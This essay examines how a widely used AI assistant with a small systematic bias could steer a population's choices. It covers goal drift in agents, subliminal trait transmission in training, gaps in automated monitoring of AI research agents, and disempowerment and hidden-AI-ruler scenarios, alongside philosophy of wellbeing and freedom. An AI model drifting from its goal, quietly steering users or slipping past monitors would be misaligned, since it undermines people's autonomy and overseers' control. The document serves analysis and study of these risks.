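In voting theory, a dictator is a person whose preference always decides the group's choice, whatever the other members want. That person need not have seized power, and might not even know they are a dictator. An AI model that advises a large part of a population could come close to being a dictator in this sense, because its advice reaches all those people at once and can lean in one direction. A conversation that looks harmless by itself can matter if a billion people have one like it every week.

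### Small pushes in the same direction

By early December 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg's report on an OpenAI briefing. The following calculation uses the number of users as an illustration and assumes a bias that nobody has found in ChatGPT.

Suppose each user has a 30% chance of going out on a given Thursday to do something that takes effort, and an assistant's bias toward easy evenings lowers that to 29.5%. Over 50 Thursdays, one person goes out 14.75 times on average instead of 15. She can't notice the difference, because her total would vary by about 3 from year to year anyway. Even if she knew her old rate was exactly 30%, she would need to keep a diary for more than 600 years to tell the two rates apart. Yet across 1.2 billion users, six million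 fewer people go out each Thursday. If everyone decided independently, chance would typically change the number going out by only about 16,000.

The total actually varies much more than that, because weather, holidays and football matches also affect many people at once. These influences come and go, but the assistant's bias is there every week. Weak nudges add up across people here, whereas in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues they added up over time in one person.

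Elections are more sensitive because a small majority settles the result for everyone. Suppose 40 million people vote, a quarter of them ask the assistant, and its fault switches the votes of one in fifty of those who ask, all in the same direction. Those 200,000 switched votes would change the margin by one percentage point. If the same 200,000 people had made independent mistakes, equally likely in either direction, most would have cancelled out, leaving a net switch of about 450 votes.

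If the assistant tips most close choices the same way, in politics, savings and free time, it decides a great deal without anyone having put it in charge. It still wouldn't be a dictator in the voting theorist's sense, because it would decide only close elections.

### The loop between models and their users

The bias in these examples has a fixed size, but it could grow if models learn from people they have already influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a loop leads a whole population to a false belief that later evidence cannot correct.

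In their model, N − 1 people and one AI adviser estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how much a weekly hobby adds to people's health in old age. In every round, each person makes her own noisy observation and combines all her observations so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI updates its estimate using theirs. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as her own.

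People in the model make one mistake. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although part of it is what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs and sends them out again. Each round trip, from the AI to the people and back, multiplies the echo by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually settles on the truth. If it is greater than 1, Qiu and colleagues prove that each person's estimate has zero chance of doing so. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12, which gives a product of 1.44. After 20 round trips, or 40 rounds, the echo of the first observations has grown almost 1,500-fold, while each person has made only 40 observations. Any errors in the first observations now outweigh everything people have seen since. In simulations, a product of 0.9 led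 to the truth, and a product of 1.1 led to a false belief in all 15 runs.

Taken literally, the formula means a chatbot with 1.2 billion users would lead them to false beliefs at almost any level of trust. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. If the AI gives all its users together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so the loop takes over only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The young people in Altman's anecdote, who do whatever ChatGPT says, would meet this condition, but someone who asks for three options and picks a fourth probably wouldn't. The model also leaves out influences that weaken the loop, such as fact-checking and what an AI system learns from sources other than its users.

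Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with a language model. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, play both an expert and the 100 people who consulted it, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. The expert's opinion was in fact a summary of theirs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, they started on both sides of the middle and were tightly grouped around 0.9 after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about real people because all 100 were copies of the same model, were told how far to trust the expert, and received no new facts.

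The evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics or religion were in people's messages. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model, which might have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

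A slow shift in who used the site could not easily explain a sudden change in the trend, but something else might have changed on the same dates. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain what caused the drops, and they call for randomised experiments. The data also records only what people typed, and people's requests can become more similar without their opinions doing so. The mathematics clearly describes how a loop could work, but nobody has shown that one is already operating among real users.

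In the model, chance determines which false belief takes hold. A faulty goal would probably make the outcome less random. If the AI slightly overstated the value of restful evenings in every round, the loop would amplify that error along with the random ones, and the population would be more likely to end up overvaluing restful evenings.

### Drift in the system's own goal

The choir case assumes that the assistant's goal stays the same throughout. Real systems may be less stable, particularly when they work for long periods without supervision. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of competitors doing better with a different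 goal, such as profit. None of these messages was an instruction to change the goal.

The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent with one that faced no pressure. If the agent without pressure put 80% of its budget into investments that fitted the goal, and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. Agents with a simple instruction to reduce emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the messages favoured profit. Agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the messages favoured lower emissions, so agents drifted away from profit as well as towards it. A more emphatic instruction to ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly, and the best agent given it, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

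In another version, agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making enough money to serve their real goal later. The longer this phase lasted, the less fully they switched back. Some of this drift was inaction, as the agents kept investments they should have sold. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents became more likely to continue the patterns in their own record as it grew longer. An assistant that has suggested quiet evenings for five years might likewise keep suggesting them.

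All the models in the study date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, again concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goal. This kind of drift normally ends with the task, because the pressure changes the text the agent is working from, not its trained parameters. A fresh copy starts with the original goal. The drift becomes permanent only if something carries it into training.

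In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on these numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession, and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The researchers found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and a small open one.

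The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a retraining method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, companies that retrain whole models may face less risk from it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, so the explanation is hard to check for its models. If the effect does occur in commercial training, a company might delete every sentence in which the old assistant recommended a quiet evening and still pass the preference on to the new one.

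Retraining on ratings from people who have got used to the choir assistant's plans would be enough to pass on its fault, even without a hidden route.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

Inherited faults become harder to catch as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either did large parts under close direction or worked more independently. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

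These are the company's own figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Outsiders can't easily check the figures. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, public knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

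Most of the remaining supervision is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags one to two in every 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week, for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel, although staff also supervise the tasks themselves.

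Anthropic designed the monitoring to detect both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It is less suited to finding a fault in the standard everyone uses to judge the work. An agent that improved the singer's assistant by raising its same-day ratings would be doing what its supervisor had asked, so the monitoring would not block it.

A human reviewer might still question the standard, but reviewers have less and less time for each piece of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers release eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic warned that occasional misalignment in current models could become more common and harder to understand as those models build their successors.

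### Why institutions have served people

Unlike the choir case, gradual disempowerment needs no faulty goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these institutions could not function without people. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because the institutions need their work and cooperation. The implicit influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

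In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. A firm that required human approval for every decision would fall behind competitors that didn't.

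Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same could happen in a state funded by taxes from AI companies. Human officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government with automated police and administration would have less reason to worry about refusal and would be better able to predict and prevent protest.

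Cultures have depended on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them, which limited the harm it could do. This limit weakens if AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read and watch, because a harmful idea could then keep circulating with few human supporters. AI could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones.

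Kulveit and colleagues describe a comfortable version of this process, which they call relative disempowerment. The economy grows, public services improve and human art flourishes, but people have less and less say in what happens. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but remain marginal in the states around them. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

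The three institutions may not keep each other in check, because fixing one can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government instead regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government would expose it more to AI's effects on culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

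This argument rests on incentives, with no data on how fast any of it would happen, and critics doubt that such a gradual process would run its full course. Competition pushes each firm or government toward its own advantage, but a fault in the goal of a widely used assistant would push voters, savers and ministers all in the same direction. The fault could also do serious damage years before machines replaced most workers, because it would affect how people use their explicit influence. The singer still has a salary and a vote, but she votes as the assistant suggests.

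However, institutions' need for people limits how far such a fault can go. If easy evenings and agreeable advice made millions of people worse at their jobs, employers would notice lower output and governments would notice lower tax receipts. Those signals would disappear if AI did the work. A hidden dictator would therefore be hardest to detect in a society where gradual disempowerment was already under way.

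### What makes reversal costly

The company behind the singer's assistant could probably restore an old version as quickly as OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but that wouldn't bring back what people and institutions had given up in the meantime. If the error becomes too hard for anyone to correct in practice, the result is lock-in.

The fault is hard to reverse partly because people have lost the skills they would need or never learned them. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work, even before it can do the job. This makes the takeover more likely. A woman who used to compare pension funds might relearn how within a few weeks. Rebuilding a profession of independent pension advisers would take much longer, because somebody would first have to train the teachers.

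Alternatives can also disappear suddenly after a gradual loss of interest. Suppose a choir that has folded needs at least 25 singers to restart, and 40 former members still live nearby. If each has a 70% chance of wanting to return, enough will come in nearly nine cases out of ten. If the chance is 40%, enough will come in only about one case in 300. On average, 16 people would still want to sing, but they would usually have no choir to join. The same applies to anything that needs a minimum number of users, such as a local newspaper or a bank branch.

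Dependence makes AI harder to give up, even for people who want to. Kulveit and colleagues expect parts of culture to become accessible only through AI, much as people need lawyers to deal with the legal system. If the singer's friends arrange their evenings through their assistants and her bank serves only customers who have one, she would lose much more than advice by cancelling hers. Countries face a similar problem. A law limiting AI's influence would mean losing some of AI's benefits, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to evade the law. If only some countries accepted that loss, the most powerful economies might be those in which people had the least say.

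Someone would also have to campaign for the change. The company's revenue is growing, and its users are satisfied and rate it highly. The people who would gain most from a revived choir don't know that they would enjoy it. A politician who asked an assistant what voters wanted would hear little about choirs. Choir conductors and pension advisers know what has disappeared, but there are few of them, and they seem to be protecting their own income.

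These obstacles may not amount to lock-in. Some people, and perhaps some communities, would refuse the assistant from the start, preserving the skills and an example of a different life. Societies have revived crafts and even languages that had almost died out, but they could do so because some people knew what was missing and wanted it back.

### Whether competing models would cancel the errors

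A sceptic can object that no single model advises everyone. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that a billion people a month use Google's Gemini app, and that Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. These monthly figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one, but ChatGPT clearly has large competitors. If one company's assistant tends to recommend quiet evenings and another's tends to recommend ambitious ones, their effects on society could cancel out.

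Faults in different models would cancel less than one might expect. Suppose k equally popular models each have a fault of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the faults, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the k faults then has a typical size √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ) times that of a single fault.

| Number of models | Unrelated faults (ρ = 0) | Partly shared faults (ρ = 0.5) |
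|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 71% |

With four large providers, half of the typical push remains even if their faults are unrelated. If the faults are partly shared, adding more providers barely helps.

Different companies' assistants are likely to share faults because the companies train on similar text and collect similar ratings, and users everywhere reward ease and agreement. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested were on average more flattering than people, which would be unlikely if each company's errors were random. Competition could make the problem worse. Krueger and colleagues found that copying the most successful systems can favour those that change their users, and the assistant that keeps the most users happy also has an advantage in the market. A company whose assistant sent the singer to more rehearsals would get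 lower ratings on Thursdays and might lose her to a competitor.

The objection is much stronger for faults that users dislike or that come from one company's mistake. Few people would stay with an assistant that lost their money, and other companies had no reason to repeat the GPT-4o update. Having several models on the market also lets people compare advice, but this doesn't help those who use one assistant and never see what another would have suggested, which may be most people.

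Even if the assistants' influences cancelled out exactly, they would still change individual choices. Suppose one assistant moves 200,000 voters to the left and another moves 200,000 to the right. The election result is unchanged, but 400,000 people have cast votes they would not have chosen for themselves. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that assistants that adapt to each user replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their theorem also applies to a loop between one person and one AI.

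## Whether anything is lost if people are content

The singer has no complaint. Her evenings are pleasant, and she would recommend the assistant to a friend. If hundreds of millions of users feel the same way, anyone who thinks something has gone badly wrong has to explain what these people have lost. The argument that they have lost nothing has three premises:

1. What matters in a person's life is her wellbeing, and wellbeing consists in being satisfied.
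2. People can tell how satisfied they are, and they report it.
3. The assistant gives them that satisfaction.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a contented person might have been happier. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, compare whole lives. If ten more years in the choir would have given the singer more pleasure than ten years of television, a hedonist can say she has lost something, however cheerful she is now. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, badly advised customers were as pleased as the others until they learned what they had bought.

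The second premise is weak for a different reason. People judge their situation by what they have come to expect. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers in an area near Calcutta described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The singer isn't deprived in this way, and she is surely right that she enjoyed last Thursday, but her rating is poor evidence of what she is missing.

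A better product could overcome both doubts. If the assistant gave people more satisfaction over their whole lives than they would have had without it, the disagreement would then be about the first premise.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you would seem to write a great poem, or to love someone who loved you back, and you would forget that you had entered. Everyone else could have a machine too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Most people say they would not enter for the rest of their lives, and Nozick concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

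It doesn't follow that we are right to care. Most people also want money, and that doesn't make money valuable in itself. The argument is better put as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people value contact with reality for its own sake because it is valuable in itself. Hedonists can respond with a better explanation of the refusals, and since 2010 philosophers have used surveys to look for one.

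Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to students, and 66 out of 79 chose reality. Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine and being offered the chance to unplug. He told some students nothing about their real life, some that they were in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The table shows these results alongside later ones from American adults recruited online.

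| Study | Choice | Share favouring reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter the machine? | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for an unknown real life? | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison? | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for a rich artist's life? | 50% |
| Weijers (2019) | Enter the machine? | 58% |
| Weijers (2019) | Enter it, when family and friends have all entered their own? | 32% |

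Few people chose prison, which is unsurprising. It is more interesting that half the students turned down the artist's life, which offered both reality and plenty of pleasure. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) defends the same explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to enter.

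These percentages are imprecise and hard to compare across studies. De Brigard had about 24 students in each group, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and the true figure for the first group could be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. Weijers warned against reading too much into the gap between his 84% and De Brigard's 13%, because the students and the conditions differed.

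Weijers also tried to remove the bias step by step. First he rewrote the question to cut out distractions, which raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points. Describing a stranger who had already spent half his life in machines, so that neither option was the status quo, added another 12 and brought the share to 55%. Only the last step isolates the status quo, but choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too, so the bias accounts for between 30% and 60% of the total shift, depending on how much of the second step is attributed to it.

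The people in De Brigard's experiment may not have been biased. Basil Smith, another philosopher, argued in 2011 that they were sensibly holding on to particular things they would lose, such as their relationships and homes. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) then tested how much relationships matter. When participants learned that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, the share who thought it best to enter rose from 42% to 68%. This suggests that many had preferred reality because their family and friends were in it.

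The surveys therefore weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. A newer version avoids status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one life they do, and in the other they are all pretending for their own gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for him, which few people find believable. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer consider a similar comparison between a real life and a simulated copy. They reply that we may prefer the real one because it does more good for others, which is a moral judgment rather than one about wellbeing. This reply works less well for the businessman, who does as much for his family in both lives. A hedonist can still argue that the intuition is mistaken, perhaps because we find it hard to imagine deception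 that nobody ever discovers.

Unlike someone in an experience machine, the singer has real dinners and real friends. Her only false belief is that she has been planning her own life. But the surveys are still relevant to her case. If we discount people's refusal to enter the machine on the grounds that they cling to what they know, we should also discount her satisfaction with an assistant she has used for five years. And if people value reality less once their friends have left it, the choir will be worth less to her once the other singers have stopped coming, even if it still exists.

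### Wants that have adapted

On a second account of wellbeing, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The usual version requires that she really get it, not just believe that she has. It explains why most people, who want a real life, would be worse off in the machine. It also implies that the minority who want to enter would be better off inside, which many people find as hard to accept as hedonism.

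On this account, the singer is doing well, since she wants quiet evenings and has them. The account leaves open whether to count the wants she has now or those she had before, a question Carroll and colleagues turned into eight rules. Derek Parfit described a case that troubles any theory that just adds up satisfied wants. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and is always available for free. Every morning you would wake with a strong desire for it and satisfy that desire within minutes. You would gain thousands of satisfied desires, yet nearly everyone would decline the offer. Parfit's answer was to count what people want for their life as a whole. The singer may have wanted to be someone who sings, and ten years of satisfied wishes for television need not outweigh that. But this larger want can fade too, which again raises the question of whether to count her present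 wants or her earlier ones.

Other philosophers asked whether some wants should count for less because of how they arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit the options left open. Elster argued that people's satisfaction can't justify an arrangement that has itself lowered their hopes. He didn't object to a Stoic deliberately training herself to want less, because she is shaping her own character, whereas the fox changes his mind without noticing.

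The singer fits this picture only partly, because she lost interest while she could still have gone to rehearsals, and the choir folded afterwards. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If people stopped wanting something only because they had adapted to losing it, they tend to want it again when it returns, but not if experience had changed their minds. Reviving the choir could test which applies to the singer. If she still preferred television after a season back in it, the lack of a choir could hardly explain her preference.

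Sen and Martha Nussbaum went further and concluded that we should judge people's situation by what they are able to do and be. Sen's standard example contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go hungry, but only the first could eat. Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in southern India who had shown no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it differently. Her list of ten central capabilities includes planning one's own life and taking part in political choices. By this standard, the singer lost little in the third year, when she could have gone back to rehearsals any week. She lost more when the choir folded, although she was equally content at both times.

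Dismissing people's contentment as mere adaptation risks paternalism. Uma Narayan objected that writers on adaptive preferences often portray women in restrictive cultures as dupes, when many of these women know what they think of the rules and are making the best bargain they can. Disabled people regularly report that their lives go well, and other people dismiss these reports as adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argued against doing so, because non-disabled people have adapted to their circumstances too. Almost all lasting desires fit the circumstances of the people who have them, as when parents come to want the kind of life that raising children allows.

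The charge is stronger in the choir case, because someone who declares that the singer's contentment doesn't count, and claims to know what she would want if she hadn't adapted, is reasoning like the benevolent AI that Turchin and Denkenberger feared. Nussbaum replies that her list protects options and leaves people free not to use them. Anyone who suspects that the singer's wants have adapted can therefore reopen the choir and invite her, but shouldn't make her go.

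### What Mill and Tocqueville feared

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted that a person who lets others choose her plan of life might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but he asked what she would then be worth as a human being. He wrote that even if machines in human form could build houses, fight battles, try cases in court and say prayers, it would be a considerable loss to exchange ordinary men and women for them.

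Mill made two claims, and only the second contradicts the first premise. The first claim is that judgment, like a muscle, weakens without use. The evidence for this is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show, and an assistant could avoid this problem by leaving people enough decisions to stay in practice. The second claim is that choosing one's own life is part of what makes it good, even if someone else would have chosen better.

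Mill considered himself a utilitarian, so he had to fit this into a theory about happiness. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have known both kinds should judge between them. The singer has known both the choir and television, and she now picks television. Mill's answer to such cases was that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily if a person's work and company don't keep it in use, and that people then take to lesser pleasures because they can no longer enjoy the others. By that reasoning, she is no longer a competent judge. This saves the theory, but it also lets Mill dismiss anyone who has known both kinds of pleasure and prefers the lesser one.

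Alexis de Tocqueville was more worried about the public as a whole. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a new kind of despotism that he thought democracies might slide into. It would be mild and far-sighted, look after people's safety and pleasures, and save them the trouble of thinking. It would care for citizens as a parent does, but try to keep them in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would rarely break anyone's will, but would soften and guide it through a web of small rules, until the nation was a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

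Two details of Tocqueville's account closely fit the choir case. He thought control over small matters was more dangerous than control over great ones, because it affects everyone daily and slowly teaches people to stop using their own will, without ever provoking resistance. He also thought elections would not solve the problem. Citizens would leave their dependence briefly to choose their masters and then return to it, and he doubted that people who had stopped directing their own affairs could choose well. A voter who has let an assistant decide how she spends her Thursdays, and then asks an assistant about the candidates, is a fair example.

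Tocqueville's account depends on the claim that habits of deference spread from small decisions to large ones, which no psychologist has properly tested. Many people leave their meals to a spouse and their taxes to an accountant and still hold stubborn political opinions. He was also thinking of a state with officials and laws, which voters can at least see.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a person can lose freedom without anyone interfering with her, because freedom requires that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in her choices. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination. By this standard, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is unfree, because he acts by permission and the master could withdraw it tomorrow. Pettit rejects the common modern view that people are free as long as others don't interfere with them, because it would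 count this slave as free.

Being content doesn't make people free in this sense. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit then argued that if a prisoner can't become free by changing what he wants, he can't become free by charming the guard into unlocking some doors either.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the theory to AI systems far more intelligent than people. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets. If an AI system has the power to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests, it dominates them, however friendly it is.

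Domination is usually a relation between agents, and the singer's assistant may not be one, but the company certainly is. An executive could change tomorrow which candidates the assistant favours, and users would have no say. At first the singer can limit this power by cancelling, but she can't easily do that once her bank serves only customers with an assistant. On Pettit's view, fixing the same-day rating would improve her evenings but leave her as dominated as before, because the company would still have just as much power over them.

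Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who is almost certain to leave you alone takes away very little of it. Republican theorists answer that your freedom would then depend on his good mood. Hedonists reply more simply that domination makes people miserable because they live in fear and have to flatter the powerful. This reply doesn't apply to a hidden master, since people don't fear or flatter a master they don't know about.

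In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales takes a position between these. He borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this and benefit from it, so his power doesn't disempower them. Bales thinks it is still domination when someone holds power over others for his own ends and they happen to benefit, but he treats it as a harm to be weighed against the benefits. On this view, the singer's exposure to the company is a harm that good enough advice could outweigh.

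### Open and hidden rule

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes two well-meaning AI rulers. The "benevolent dictator" rules openly. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, and it enforces its rules through constant surveillance. Most people approve, though some find life rather pointless because they can't shape their society and the AI has left them nothing difficult to do. The "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It might avert a nuclear war in a way that everyone attributes to luck. People keep the feeling of controlling their own destiny, but they also endure a good deal of suffering that the AI could prevent only by revealing itself.

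The comparison doesn't isolate what concealment adds, because the two rulers also differ in how much they intervene. Suppose instead that two countries use the same choir assistant, with the same fault and suggestions. In one country, the company announces every January how much the assistant favours easy evenings. In the other, nobody knows about the fault. A hedonist would find little difference between the two countries in the first year, except that some people who hear the announcement might be annoyed.

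But the singer can correct for the fault only in the open country, for instance by mentally adding half a point to every rehearsal. There she can also complain to a regulator or move to a competitor. She knows how far her quiet life is her own doing, and she has reason to care about that if she takes pride in her choices. If she keeps the assistant anyway, we learn something about what she thinks of being steered, whereas in the closed country we learn only that she hasn't noticed it. The argument from contentment relies on treating people's silence as acceptance, which we have no grounds to do when the fault is concealed.

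In the choir case, the company doesn't know about the fault either, so nobody is keeping a secret. That makes the company less blameworthy than the protector god, but the singer is no better able to respond. Disclosure would also leave anyone who values feeling in control with less of that feeling, like the discontented subjects of Tegmark's dictator.

### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's very short story *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) raises the question of whether anything is still wrong when there is no fault and no concealment. A magic earring gives its wearer advice, and the first thing it whispers is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. From then on, its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims only at the wearer's own happiness. A book records 274 wearers,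 none of whom ever regretted following the advice.

At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally it directs individual muscles through hisses and clicks that the wearer obeys by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large families. When a sage investigates, the priests who prepare the dead for burial admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in thought, had wasted away. The sage puts on the earring, questions it for two hours, and then advises the city to lock it in the deepest vault.

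Readers began to argue about the story the day it appeared. One asked why it matters who is living such a good life, as long as someone is. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals, and then live much the same life, only better.

The argument revived online in 2026, after one writer compared using the chatbot Claude as a daily diary and planner to wearing the earring. A defender of the earring replied that its wearers don't die. The defender argued that they still act like themselves and love their families, which requires their memories and character, so if their brains no longer hold these, the earring must, and the wearer has moved to better hardware. The defender cited Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and stories by Greg Egan in which a jewel learns to imitate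 a person's brain and then replaces it. On this reading, the opening whisper is an honest warning to people who would regard the process as death.

Critics answered that Egan's jewel makes the decisions a person would have made, while the earring makes better ones. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games, but he would be doing less of the playing himself. Others doubted that a model of someone is enough for that person to go on living, since a scientist who can predict an ant's behaviour doesn't have a living ant in her head. The earring would also have no reason to keep the wearer's character if a different one would be happier. The story doesn't mention whether the wearers' personalities changed, so it can't settle the dispute. In reply, the defender compared the earring to medication for attention problems, which helps people do what they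 already wanted to, but conceded that present AI systems are far less trustworthy.

The defender's standard is demanding in the singer's case. Her brain is healthy and nobody has replaced her, but the assistant gave her different goals instead of preserving her own. Even someone who would happily wear the earring could therefore object to the assistant.

Another reader complained in 2012 that the wasted brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a harder case: glasses that make honest people look trustworthy and salad taste amazing, with a dial running from 0 to 1. Wearers follow no instructions and make every decision themselves, based on their altered perceptions. This resembles the case of the singer, who never received an order either, except that the wearers know about the dial and set it themselves.

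### Chosen delegation and delegation that just happened

The examples suggest three questions about any transfer of decisions. Did the person choose it, did she know what she was handing over, and can she take it back?

| | Chosen | Informed | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball coach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whispering earring | Yes, against its own advice | Partly, since it gives no reasons | At first, but hardly once obedience is a reflex |
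| Tegmark's open dictator | Not by each person | Yes | No |
| Choir assistant | Only the first uses | No | On paper |

The singer chose an assistant that drafted messages. Each later step was small and she didn't refuse it, but nobody ever asked her about their combined effect. Unchosen influence isn't automatically wrong, since people acquire their accents, friendships and careers in much the same way. The assistant's influence differs because it comes from a single company that could change it overnight.

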